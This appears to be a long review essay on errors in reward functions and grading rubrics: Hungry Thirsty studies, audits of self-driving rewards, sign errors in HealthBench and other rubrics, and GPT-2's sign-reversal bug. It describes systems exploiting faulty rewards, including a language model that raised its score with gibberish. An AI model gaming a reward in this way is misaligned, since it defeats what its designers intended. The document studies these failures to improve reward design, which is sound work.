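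Now take an agent that leaves for the food and gets there before it becomes thirsty. The walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent can then eat for ten steps on average, earning 1 for each of the first nine and −0.35 for the tenth, when thirst returns. The walk back costs 9 points, and the drink at the end earns 0.3. The whole trip earns

2.7 + 9 − 0.35 − 9 + 0.3 = 2.65

in 29 steps. Drinking for 29 steps would have earned 8.7.

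On that trip, the agent walked nine steps without becoming thirsty, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. On the other trips, it has to turn back without eating. Counting both kinds, the average trip takes about 17 steps and loses about 1.4 points. The table gives approximate returns over 200 steps for three rewards, with the four numbers in the same order as the states above.

| Reward | Always drink | Fetch food, return when thirsty |
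|---|---|---|
| P25's: −1, 0.3, −0.35, 1 | 60 | −17 |
| Same ranking: −1, −0.8, −0.9, 1 | −160 | −103 |
| Simple correct reward: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 45 |

The second reward ranks the four states exactly as P25 did, but it makes fetching food worth more than drinking, so P25's ranking was not enough to cause the failure. The cause was the positive 0.3, which the agent can collect at every step by standing still.

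The result depends on the distance to the food. When the food is only 3 steps away, the same calculation gives about 64 for fetching food under P25's reward and 60 for drinking, which is too close for a rough calculation to show which option scores higher.

Another participant, P23, understood that rewards accumulate but still got the amounts wrong. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's final reward, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, still gave 0.5 for that state. At a distance of 3 steps, fetching food earns about 124 under this reward and drinking earns 100. At 9 steps, fetching food earns only about 77. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one.

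### How far this resembles static comparison

P25's mistake resembles static comparison, because P25 seems to have read the reward function as a description of how good each state is. The four numbers are reasonable as a description, but P25 didn't account for the algorithm adding them up over 200 steps, much as someone who writes 6S = P doesn't account for the multiplication.

Booth and colleagues do not make this connection, and there are reasons to be careful with it. P25 did not swap quantities, since the numbers follow the order P25 stated. The task also made a swap unlikely, because participants typed a number for each named state and had no equation to write backwards.

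The sum is also much harder to check than the classroom problem. Checking S = 6P takes one multiplication, while checking a reward for Hungry Thirsty means working out what an agent will do over many steps when it becomes thirsty at random. A designer could fully understand returns and still misjudge this sum.

Ranking the states didn't always lead to failure either. If 25 people ranked them and 14 submitted rewards that worked everywhere, at least 9 did both. Booth and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the people who ranked states failed more often than the others.

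The error is probably at least as similar to giving importance weights without specifying a range, since both treat an exchange rate as a statement of importance.

### Whether designers notice a faulty reward

People usually find such faults by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 other practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. But an agent behaving well is weak evidence that its reward function is right, because behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

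Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, first with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and then with 0.8. For each discount factor, they ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the real task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

As a result, many participants tuned their rewards to one particular set-up. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easy layouts, and retrained agents on all of their rewards using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. P20 abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm for another that scored 1,031. Under a stricter definition, based on the average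 over the three algorithms, the count is 11 of 24. A designer who had reversed a weight could easily blame the algorithm for the result, or find settings that hid the mistake.

Reading a reward function doesn't reliably reveal its faults either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, written by participants in the earlier study, and asked which in each pair better fitted an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. When they had only the reward functions and the ranked runs, the practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

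The practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of runs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If they agree on five pairs out of six, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

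Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the same score on people setting weights themselves. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. They learned an expert's preferences from 15 pairs of video clips, in each of which the expert had marked the better landing. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the agreement score.

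Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five people's rewards. The standard error of the 20% average was 0.20, the largest possible for five success rates with that average, so one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. These four had adequate training and a clear set of examples, and the people without the score changed their weights an average of 50 times.

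The groups were very small, so the size of the benefit (p = 0.042) is uncertain. The method is promising for detecting reversed weights because the expert's judgements don't depend on the weights being tested. But it would catch a reversal only if some pairs of clips set the two qualities against each other.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

The people in these sessions had limited time and little at stake. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, audited rewards that researchers had developed for their own work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in depth, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight checks. The table omits the one for counting the same outcome twice because they gave no total for it.

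| What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for driving style instead of outcomes, with no safeguard against side effects | 13 of 19 clearly reward style |
| A worse trip gets a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| The return justifies driving at an unacceptable risk of crashing | 9 of 9 |
| A trained car exploits a loophole | no catastrophic cases, one minor one |
| The reward omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
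| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| The paper leaves out part of the problem's definition | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The team could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

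One of the seven came from a paper by Chen and colleagues about driving through a roundabout. The car earns points every tenth of a second for its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, and loses 0.1 for the time taken. A crash costs 10 points. At the ideal speed the car earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it earns back the cost of a crash in about 0.2 seconds. A car that crashes halfway round a 125-metre route has driven for 12.5 seconds and has a return of

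125 × 4.9 − 10 − 1 = 601.5,

where the extra 1 is for leaving the lane. A parked car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second until time runs out, for a return of −50.

This is the same kind of fault as P25's. The reward of 5 arrives ten times a second, so it quickly outweighs a penalty of 10 that looks severe beside a single reward. The reward function still favours safe driving over crashing, since a completed trip earns 1,225. It fails when the car can't yet drive safely and should stay where it is.

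A mismatch in units may explain another of the seven. A reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. Destroying the car would then reduce the reward as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The weight may have been meant for a damage scale with much larger numbers.

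### The exchange rate between crashes and arrivals

Both of the remaining rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, with a crash worst, staying parked in the middle and arriving best. Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk of a crash each one would justify. Let p be the chance of arriving and 1 − p the chance of crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

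where G is the return. Rearranging this gives the number of arrivals that make up for one crash:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)].

The simpler of the two rewards comes from a paper by Isele and colleagues about turning at intersections. The car gets 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for a crash, and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20.

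| Outcome | Time penalty | Other points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Arrive | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

The exchange rate is 9.1/1.8, or about 5, so under this reward a car should stay parked unless it completes more than about five successful turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, which puts the break-even point at one crash every 0.11 kilometres. This calculation ignores discounting, but discounting each step by 1% would raise the rate only to about 7.

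The other reward has a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that even drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash 2,000 times less often than that. To demand the same standard at the intersection, the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

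The designers would probably not have accepted one crash per five turns if someone had asked them about that trade-off directly. The same reward sounds more cautious when described as "a crash is ten times as bad as an arrival is good."

Some of the small penalties may have been deliberate. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a huge penalty may teach it never to move, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. And all eight teams that described their process had adjusted their rewards until the car behaved well enough, which suggests that they did not choose an exchange rate at all.

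The audit provides little evidence about reversal errors. An auditor can recognise a reversed ratio only by knowing the intended one, and the published rewards don't come with a statement such as "a crash is a thousand times as bad as a late arrival". All the rewards that penalised crashes did at least have the right sign.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a way to set weights without asking for ratios. People choose which of two outcomes they prefer, and each choice rules out some combinations of weights. In the intersection example, suppose a designer would rather keep the car parked than accept one crash per 1,000 successful turns. With the other numbers fixed, the crash penalty must then be more than about 1,800. The designer never writes an equation and so can't reverse one, but could still mark the wrong outcome.

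Published rewards for other machines have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of test tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained robots, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two authors who rated the videos judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Because quirks of training can also produce strange movement, the researchers programmed two robots by hand, one to hop facing backwards and one to rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained robots, which shows that the rewards themselves are at fault. Only two people rated the movement, but few others would count rocking in place as walking.

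### Wrong beliefs about the task

A designer may also write a reward that fits the task as they imagine it but not the real task. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the supervisor confuses the switches, a reward for pressing the switch they believe is safe sends the robot to the unsafe state.

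The result is the exact opposite of what the supervisor wanted, as with a fully reversed preference, but the supervisor did not reverse anything when writing the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in such a case no reward can be right in both the supervisor's picture of the task and the real task. Their proof relies on a setup in which the robot can do nothing after pressing a switch and rewards attach to actions, so the supervisor can reward only the press. A rule that rewarded reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. This is a good argument for Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes instead of behaviour.

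Beliefs also affect the feedback that people give to reward models. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran an experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan a route for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. They never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't find out which was true.

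Everyone then rated how likely the elf was to slip and gave three kinds of feedback on planned routes. They chose between two routes, dragged parts of a route to a better place, and put obstacles in the elf's way to force a new plan. The researchers scored each response by how closely it matched the best route for slippery ground or for stable ground.

The instructions shifted this score by about one standard deviation, although the goal stayed the same. Ratings of the danger of slipping accounted for a little over half of the shift among people who saw pictures of grass and about a third among those who saw ice. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

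The random assignment shows that the instructions changed the feedback, but they may not have done so only by changing people's beliefs. One text began "BE CAREFUL!", which people may have just obeyed, and a single five-point question is a crude measure of belief. The two descriptions were also far more extreme than most real misunderstandings.

Even so, the experiment shows how a learning system could infer the wrong preferences from people's choices. If people choose long detours because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, a reward model that assumes they know it is firm will learn that they like detours. Someone who later found this preference in the model might suspect that labels had been swapped, even though every label matched what the rater meant.

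### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have measured how many people reverse the relation when they write a reward from a given proportional sentence. A search for one found nothing, but it was not exhaustive.

The existing studies can't be used to count these errors indirectly. The goal in Hungry Thirsty was to eat as much as possible, so there was no ratio to reverse. The spacecraft designers worked from pairs of videos. The driving audit covered finished rewards but had no record of the preferences behind them, and the people who planned the elf's route did not write a reward.

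The sessions run by Booth and colleagues come closest to showing how people turn stated preferences into rewards, because participants said what they wanted just before typing numbers. P25's numbers matched the order P25 had stated, but this is only one participant, who ranked the states without saying how many times better one was than another.

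## Audits of rubrics with reversed signs and reversed weights

Rubrics are easier than driving rewards to audit for reversals, because each criterion describes a behaviour in words. If a criterion describes helpful advice but its points are negative, a reader can see that something is wrong.

Physicians found mistakes of this kind in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing language models. Clinicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all.

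### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench uses the standard weighted sum, with positive points for desirable behaviours and negative points for faults. A response's score is

(points for all the criteria the response meets) / (sum of all the positive points in the rubric).

Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria, worth +10 and +5, and a fault worth −5. A response that meets the +10 criterion but commits the fault scores (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. A response that meets both positive criteria and avoids the fault scores 1, and one that commits the fault and meets neither positive criterion scores −0.33. A model's overall score is the average over all the conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1.

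### Sign errors that the physicians found

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. A language model translated the rubrics and drafted changes, such as replacing foreign emergency numbers, but was told not to change the points or their signs. A specialist physician then edited each case. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing which wording came from the model and which from the specialist, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining questions.

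The clearest sign error was in a conversation where the user asked whether to call an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain, sweating and falling blood pressure. One criterion deducted 8 points from a response that "instructs the user on what to do when emergency services are arriving", which included following the dispatcher's instructions and staying on the line. The physicians changed the points to +8 and kept the text, except to adapt it to the Japanese emergency number.

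To see the effect of such an error, suppose that the rubric has only two other criteria, each worth 10 points.

| Response | Score with −8 | Score with +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both other criteria and gives the emergency advice | 12/20 = 0.60 | 28/28 = 1.00 |
| Meets both other criteria but omits the advice | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/28 = 0.71 |
| Meets one other criterion and gives the advice | 2/20 = 0.10 | 18/28 = 0.64 |

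With the wrong sign, the best response scores 0.40 less than one that leaves out the emergency advice. The error also removes 8 points from the denominator, so the incomplete response gets a perfect score.

Another faulty criterion was for a conversation in which the user wants a yes-or-no answer on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. The rubric gave 10 points to a response that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". But that statement is correct, even according to the justification provided with the criterion.

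One reviewer thought the +10 should be a large penalty. That would have been the wrong fix, because a grader that missed the word "incorrectly" would then have deducted points from every response that gave the right answer. The final version keeps the +10 and changes "incorrectly" to "correctly". When a criterion's sign and wording disagree, either could be the mistake, and changing the one that was right can reverse the criterion.

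The original criterion may have done less harm than it seems. A grader that overlooked "incorrectly" would have given the 10 points to the right responses, but one that took the word literally could never have awarded them, since nobody can incorrectly state something true. The right answer would then have fallen short of a full score. A neighbouring criterion, which gave 2 points for a concise answer saying that an unknown herbal mix can cure migraines, was more clearly wrong, and the physicians changed its score to −2.

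### Contradictions and duplicates

Some criteria conflicted because several physicians had contributed to one rubric. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks when to take her antidepressant so that she feels less groggy. The rubric gave 7 points for suggesting "the possibility of split dosing or skipping a dose" if fatigue builds up. It also deducted 10 points for recommending such changes without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first. A response that suggested skipping a dose without that advice would therefore gain 7 points and lose 10.

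The two criteria don't strictly contradict each other, because a response could suggest split doses, tell the woman to ask her psychiatrist first, and earn the 7 points. But another criterion deducted 8 points for suggesting that such changes *always* require seeing a healthcare provider first, so the response would have to recommend a consultation without saying it is always necessary. The same rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine to counter drowsiness and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding.

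Counting these pairs as reversals would be misleading, because one physician may have thought adjusting doses was reasonable and another may have thought it was dangerous, and each may have chosen the sign that matched their view. The Japanese physicians took the cautious view and changed the +7 to −10. For caffeine, they added a limit of about 200 to 300 mg a day, which lets a response recommend a moderate amount without penalty.

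Other criteria had the right signs but counted the same behaviour twice. A rubric about leg cramps gave 10 points for advising immediate medical care if there were signs of a blood clot, and deducted 10 for failing to advise it. A response with the advice scored +10 and one without it scored −10, a difference of 20 points for a behaviour that appeared to be worth 10. The doubling isn't visible in the list of weights, because each weight is reasonable by itself. The physicians deleted the negative copy, along with a similar one worth −9.

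### How common the sign errors were

Reviewers flagged 67 items in the 79 cases. Hisada and colleagues trace roughly a third of these (which would be about 22) to the original rubrics, about five to the translation and about eighteen to the language model's drafts. Only some of the items from the original rubrics were sign errors. The others included duplicates, contradictions, doubtful medical claims and unfinished sentences such as "Uses heavily technical terms like."

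Hisada and colleagues don't count sign errors separately, but of the about 1,000 criteria that appear in both the translated and the final rubrics, only 14 have different points. Even if all 14 changes corrected a sign, the rate would be about 1.4%, and a few more signs corrected by rewording, as with the herbal mix, would not raise it much.

This rate is far below the 25% to 40% of people who reverse the students-and-professors problem, but it is a share of criteria, not people, and choosing between a plus and a minus is easier than relating two quantities. A low rate per criterion can still affect many rubrics. HealthBench rubrics in this sample average 13 criteria, so if 1% of signs were wrong at random, about one rubric in eight would contain an error.

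The sample may not represent HealthBench as a whole, because Hisada and colleagues chose conversations with patients and other laypeople, partly by medical specialty and by how much adaptation each seemed to need. The reviewers could also have missed a wrong sign, since they were checking many other things, including drug names and clinical guidelines.

Overall scores would not have exposed these mistakes, because in a test of 79 conversations, losing 0.40 on one of them lowers a model's average by only 0.005. When Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with both the translated and final rubrics, the mean score rose by only 0.027 and the ranking stayed similar. Yet in the conversations that were the same in both versions, the grader changed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it regraded unchanged criteria. Most of that difference came from adapting the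 rubrics to Japan, and correcting signs can account for only a little of it.

### Why negative criteria invite mistakes

The sign of a criterion depends on whether the behaviour is good or bad and on whether the sentence describes doing it or not doing it.

| Wording | Correct sign |
|---|---|
| "Advises calling an ambulance" | + |
| "Does not advise calling an ambulance" | − |
| "Advises waiting until morning" | − |
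| "Does not advise waiting until morning" | + |

The word "not" appears once with a positive number and once with a negative one, so the wording alone can't determine the sign. A writer who thinks only about the topic, that calling an ambulance is vital, could easily give both sentences in the table a large positive number, which is right for the first but wrong for the second.

For some criteria, a reviewer who sees only the wording can't tell whether the weight should be positive or negative. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of financial and legal questions with expert rubrics, gives "The response discusses IRC Section 355" as an example of a negative criterion for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. For a question about Section 355 itself, the same criterion could deserve positive points.

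*Rubrics as Rewards* has a similar problem. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, and their instructions for medical questions require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to have a weight of −1 or −2. The negative weights are consistent with these openings, which both describe faults. But the paper's weighted sum gives pitfalls a weight of +0.9, which fits only pitfalls that describe the absence of a fault.

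One of the sample pitfalls in the instructions is "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer." Suppose a rubric contains this pitfall, with a weight of 0.9, and an essential criterion for identifying (B), with a weight of 1.0. The table shows the scores with the pitfall as written and with it reworded to match its positive weight.

| Response | Pitfall as written | Pitfall reworded as "Identifies (B)" |
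|---|---|---|
| Identifies (B) | 1.0/1.9 = 0.53 | 1.9/1.9 = 1.00 |
| Does not identify (B) | 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 | 0/1.9 = 0.00 |

The unchanged wording nearly cancels the reward for the right answer. Gunjal and colleagues may have reworded the pitfalls before training, and a grader may sometimes have inferred what a pitfall was for. But their two datasets contain about 42,000 pitfalls, so even an occasional mismatch could affect many rubrics. These criteria show how a sensible house style can cause reversals when someone later changes the weights. Language models wrote them, so they can't be used to estimate how often people choose the wrong sign.

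### When the grader reverses the sign

A rubric with the right signs can still reward a fault if the grader judges whether the response is good instead of whether it meets the criterion. For a criterion such as "gives misleading legal information", worth −8, the grader should return 1 if the response is misleading and 0 if it isn't. A grader that returns 1 for good responses deducts 8 points from every accurate answer and none from the misleading ones.

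Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, try to prevent this with explicit instructions. Their benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions and 12,337 criteria written by legal experts, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench. The instructions tell the grader to decide whether a negative criterion applies, not whether the response is good. In a worked example, a correct answer does not meet the criterion "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information".

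HealthBench's instructions to its grader contain almost the same warning. The designers must have expected this confusion or already seen it, but the warnings don't show how often it happens.

The grader for the Japanese rubrics also sees each criterion's points, which might affect its verdict. In the conversations that had not changed, its verdict differed on 51.8% of the criteria with new points. But few criteria had new points, and the physicians had also reworded at least some of them, so this figure doesn't show whether the changed signs or the new wording affected how the grader read the text.

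Chen and colleagues also have a check that could catch a wrong sign, whether the author or the grader is responsible. They score answers from three sizes of language model from the same family, and flag a rubric if the scores clearly contradict the expected order. If a rubric wrongly assigns −8 to useful advice, a large model that gives the advice could score below a small one that doesn't.

The check will miss many single errors because the rubrics have 19 criteria on average. Suppose the large model leads by 10 points on everything else and is the only one to give the advice, which is worth 8 points. The right sign would increase its lead to 18 points. The wrong sign would reduce it to 2, but the order would still be correct, so the check would miss the error. A flagged rubric also isn't necessarily faulty, because a smaller model may give the better answer to a particular question.

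### Weights that conflict with judged importance

A rubric can have all the right signs and still give most of its points to the wrong criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Snorkel AI, checked 60 rubrics written by human experts for this problem. Half came from GDPval, which tests models on professional work such as writing reports, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests them on command-line tasks. The researchers report that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score gave more weight to less essential criteria.

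They began by asking a panel of five whether each criterion was essential to the task. From the votes they calculated the *content validity ratio*, a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. If n of the five call a criterion essential, the ratio is

(n − 2.5) / 2.5.

It is 1 if all five do, 0.2 if three do, and −1 if none do. The table shows an invented rubric for a memo that recommends a business decision.

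| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the right decision | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Reports the main figure | 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Uses the right file name | 3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Has clear headings | 4 | 1 | −0.6 |

Aich and colleagues then calculated the *rank correlation* between the weights and the ratios. It is 1 if both put the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are exact opposites. In the example, the recommendation ranks fourth by weight but first by votes, a difference of three places. The other criteria, from top to bottom, differ by one, zero and two places. With no ties, the correlation is 1 minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by n(n² − 1), where n is now the number of criteria:

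1 − 6 × (9 + 1 + 0 + 4) / (4 × 15) = −0.4.

A negative result means that the weights tend to contradict the panel's judgement, though some pairs may still be in the right order. In the example, the main figure has more weight than the headings, as the panel would want.

*Failure score retention* is the largest share of the total score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel called essential. In the 14-point example, a memo with the wrong recommendation keeps 12 points (86%) and one without the main figure keeps 9 (64%), so the measure is 0.86.

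In the real rubrics, the weights agreed weakly with the panel, with an average rank correlation of 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated. In each of the other 12, all the criteria had the same ratio, so they could not be ranked.

Chance could account for about as many negative correlations as there are rubrics that Aich and colleagues describe as weighting their criteria backwards, which is ten. The rubrics average roughly 15 criteria, and for lists of that length, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If every rubric had the same weak underlying agreement of 0.195, about 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. This calculation is rough because the rubrics differ in length, but the result is consistent with all the rubric writers agreeing slightly with the panel and none reversing the weights.

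Average failure score retention was 0.95, which partly reflects the number of criteria. In a rubric with 15 equally weighted criteria, failing any one of them leaves 93% of the score. On average, the criteria that most of the panel called essential carried 84% of the total weight, so the rubric authors had not generally neglected them.

The panel is the main reason for caution. A language model invented five experts for each task from the task's instructions alone, then played their parts. For a review of emergency heart care, they included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a documentation auditor. All five opinions came from the same model, so they probably share its blind spots. The human author may also have known which mistakes matter most in practice.

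The study therefore measured disagreement between the rubric authors' weights and a simulated panel. Some of that disagreement may come from how an author divided the task into criteria. If an author splits an essential requirement into five criteria worth 2 points each and gives formatting a single criterion worth 4, the formatting criterion ranks first by weight, even though the requirement is worth 10 points in total.

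These measures also use the absolute value of each weight, so the −8 for helpful emergency instructions would count as 8. If the panel considered the instructions essential, the faulty criterion would make the rubric look better.

Aich and colleagues provide good evidence that reading the criteria isn't enough to find misplaced weights. They moved points from essential to inessential criteria in 35 rubrics without changing the text. Shifting about a quarter of the points lowered the average correlation from 0.19 to −0.52, but 16 of 17 other quality measures, most of them based on the text, did not change. A reviewer who checks only whether each criterion is clear and relevant would probably miss the problem too.

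### Choosing severity before points

The experts who wrote the *PRBench* rubrics had to pick one of six descriptive levels for each criterion before choosing a numerical weight within that level's range.

| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 |
| Important | 4 to 7 |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

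Akyürek and colleagues say this encourages people to think in terms of a hierarchy and makes the weights more consistent. It should also prevent some sign errors. An expert who has just called emergency instructions "critically important" is unlikely to enter −8, and a form that enforced the ranges would reject that number.

The levels are less likely to help with a criterion that describes an omission, such as "fails to tell the user to call an ambulance". An expert thinking about the ambulance might choose "critically important" and, under the form's rules, would then assign 8 to 10 points for leaving the advice out. To avoid this, the expert has to judge the behaviour the sentence describes rather than the sentence's topic. Asking "Is a response better or worse if this sentence is true of it?" might work better than a list of levels, but that is a guess.

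Levels also limit how badly an author can misjudge a ratio. A critically important criterion always has more weight than an important one, and between 2.7 and 10 times the weight of a slightly important one. An author who wants one criterion to count three times as much as another still has to work out two numbers in that ratio. The levels don't address range insensitivity, because "critically important" doesn't specify how large an improvement the author has in mind.

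Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in the finished rubrics, but this doesn't test the method, because there was no comparison with experts who chose numbers directly. The agreement was also about whether the criteria were clear and valid, not their weights. In the Japanese study, two reviewers approved a similar share, 93.6%, and the criteria they didn't approve included serious sign errors.

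### Estimating weights from comparisons

Another option is to derive the weights from pairwise comparisons of the criteria instead of asking anyone for numbers. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model make these comparisons. They want to avoid two problems: equal weights treat trivial criteria like essential ones, and language models are inconsistent when they weight a whole list at once.

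The model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, because the order can affect its answer. If it picks the same criterion both times, the method records a fixed ratio in that criterion's favour, such as 3 to 1; otherwise the method records a tie. The method then finds the weights that best fit all the ratios.

Suppose the model rates accuracy above completeness, completeness above tone, and accuracy above tone, each by 3 to 1. No weights can match all three ratios, because the first two imply that accuracy should count nine times as much as tone, while the direct comparison gives three. The method produces compromise weights of about 0.58 for accuracy, 0.28 for completeness and 0.14 for tone, so accuracy counts about 2.1 times as much as completeness and 4.3 times as much as tone. If the comparisons conflict too much, the model is shown its earlier answers and repeats all the comparisons.

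As with choices between pairs of driving outcomes, there is no equation to reverse, but the method loses the size of each preference. It treats "slightly more important" and "ten times more important" alike, and the fixed ratio between weights can decide the result. In one of the study's examples, the right answer to a question about the capital of France is compared with a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing. If accuracy, the heading and the closing are the only criteria, equal weights give the wrong answer twice the score of the right one. The two answers tie if accuracy has twice the weight of each other criterion, and the right answer wins only if the ratio is higher.

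Like Baron's test for inconsistent ratios, the test for conflicting comparisons would miss a complete reversal, such as when a programmer enters every ratio the wrong way round.

Yang and colleagues report that their weights predicted preferences between pairs of responses better than equal weights and several other methods on six benchmarks. This is evidence that the comparisons are useful, but not that human authors had chosen bad weights, because the study removed any weights that came with the rubrics before it began. The new weights are all positive, so if a criterion describes a fault, a response with that fault would earn points unless someone reworded the criterion first.

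### Slips, merged rubrics and translation errors

The −8 for helpful emergency instructions could have come about in at least four ways. The physician may have typed a minus by accident. The criterion may have first read "*fails* to instruct the user", for which −8 was correct, and someone may have simplified the wording without changing the sign. Two physicians may have disagreed, one of whom considered the instructions a distraction from the question about the air ambulance. Or the physician may have wanted to reward the instructions but chosen a negative number to match how terrible the emergency seemed.

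Only the last of these is a translation error like those in the classroom experiments, but the finished criterion is the same in all four cases.

Surrounding evidence sometimes makes one explanation more likely. Hisada and colleagues attribute the conflict between the +7 and −10 on changing doses to merging several physicians' rubrics, which requires no mistake by any of them. According to the justification attached to the herbal mix criterion, the statement was correct. The criterion's writer therefore seems to have chosen the right sign, and the word "incorrectly" looks more like an editing slip than evidence of a reversed preference.

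The rubrics in the Snorkel study are even harder to interpret, because low weights on essential criteria could reflect a reversed ratio, a considered judgement or little thought about weights. None of the audits recorded what the rubric writers wanted before they chose their numbers, so the audits can't show what reasoning led to a faulty sign or weight.

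## What happened when machines ran a faulty specification

Training a system on a faulty reward could expose the fault, because the system behaves absurdly and someone notices. It could also hide the fault behind a rising score, or turn a small fault into a large one. The classroom experiments can't show which of these happens, because the students wrote their programs on paper and never ran them. Records of real training runs are more informative, although most of the faults in them did not come from translating a sentence into a reward.

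### A reward with the wrong sign

The best-known case happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Labellers picked the best of four continuations. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to raise the reward model's score.

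The total reward also included a penalty for drifting from the text the original GPT-2 would have written. Without this penalty, the model raised its score by producing gibberish such as "easily easily easily".

A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't print the code, but most likely the penalty was part of the reward, so the first reversal turned it into a bonus for unnatural text and the second turned it back into a penalty.

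| Reward model's score | Drift from natural text | Text that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| added | penalised | fluent and cheerful |
| subtracted | rewarded | incoherent |
| subtracted | penalised | fluent and as bad as possible |

With the correct signs, the ideal model writes a continuation y with a probability proportional to

ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

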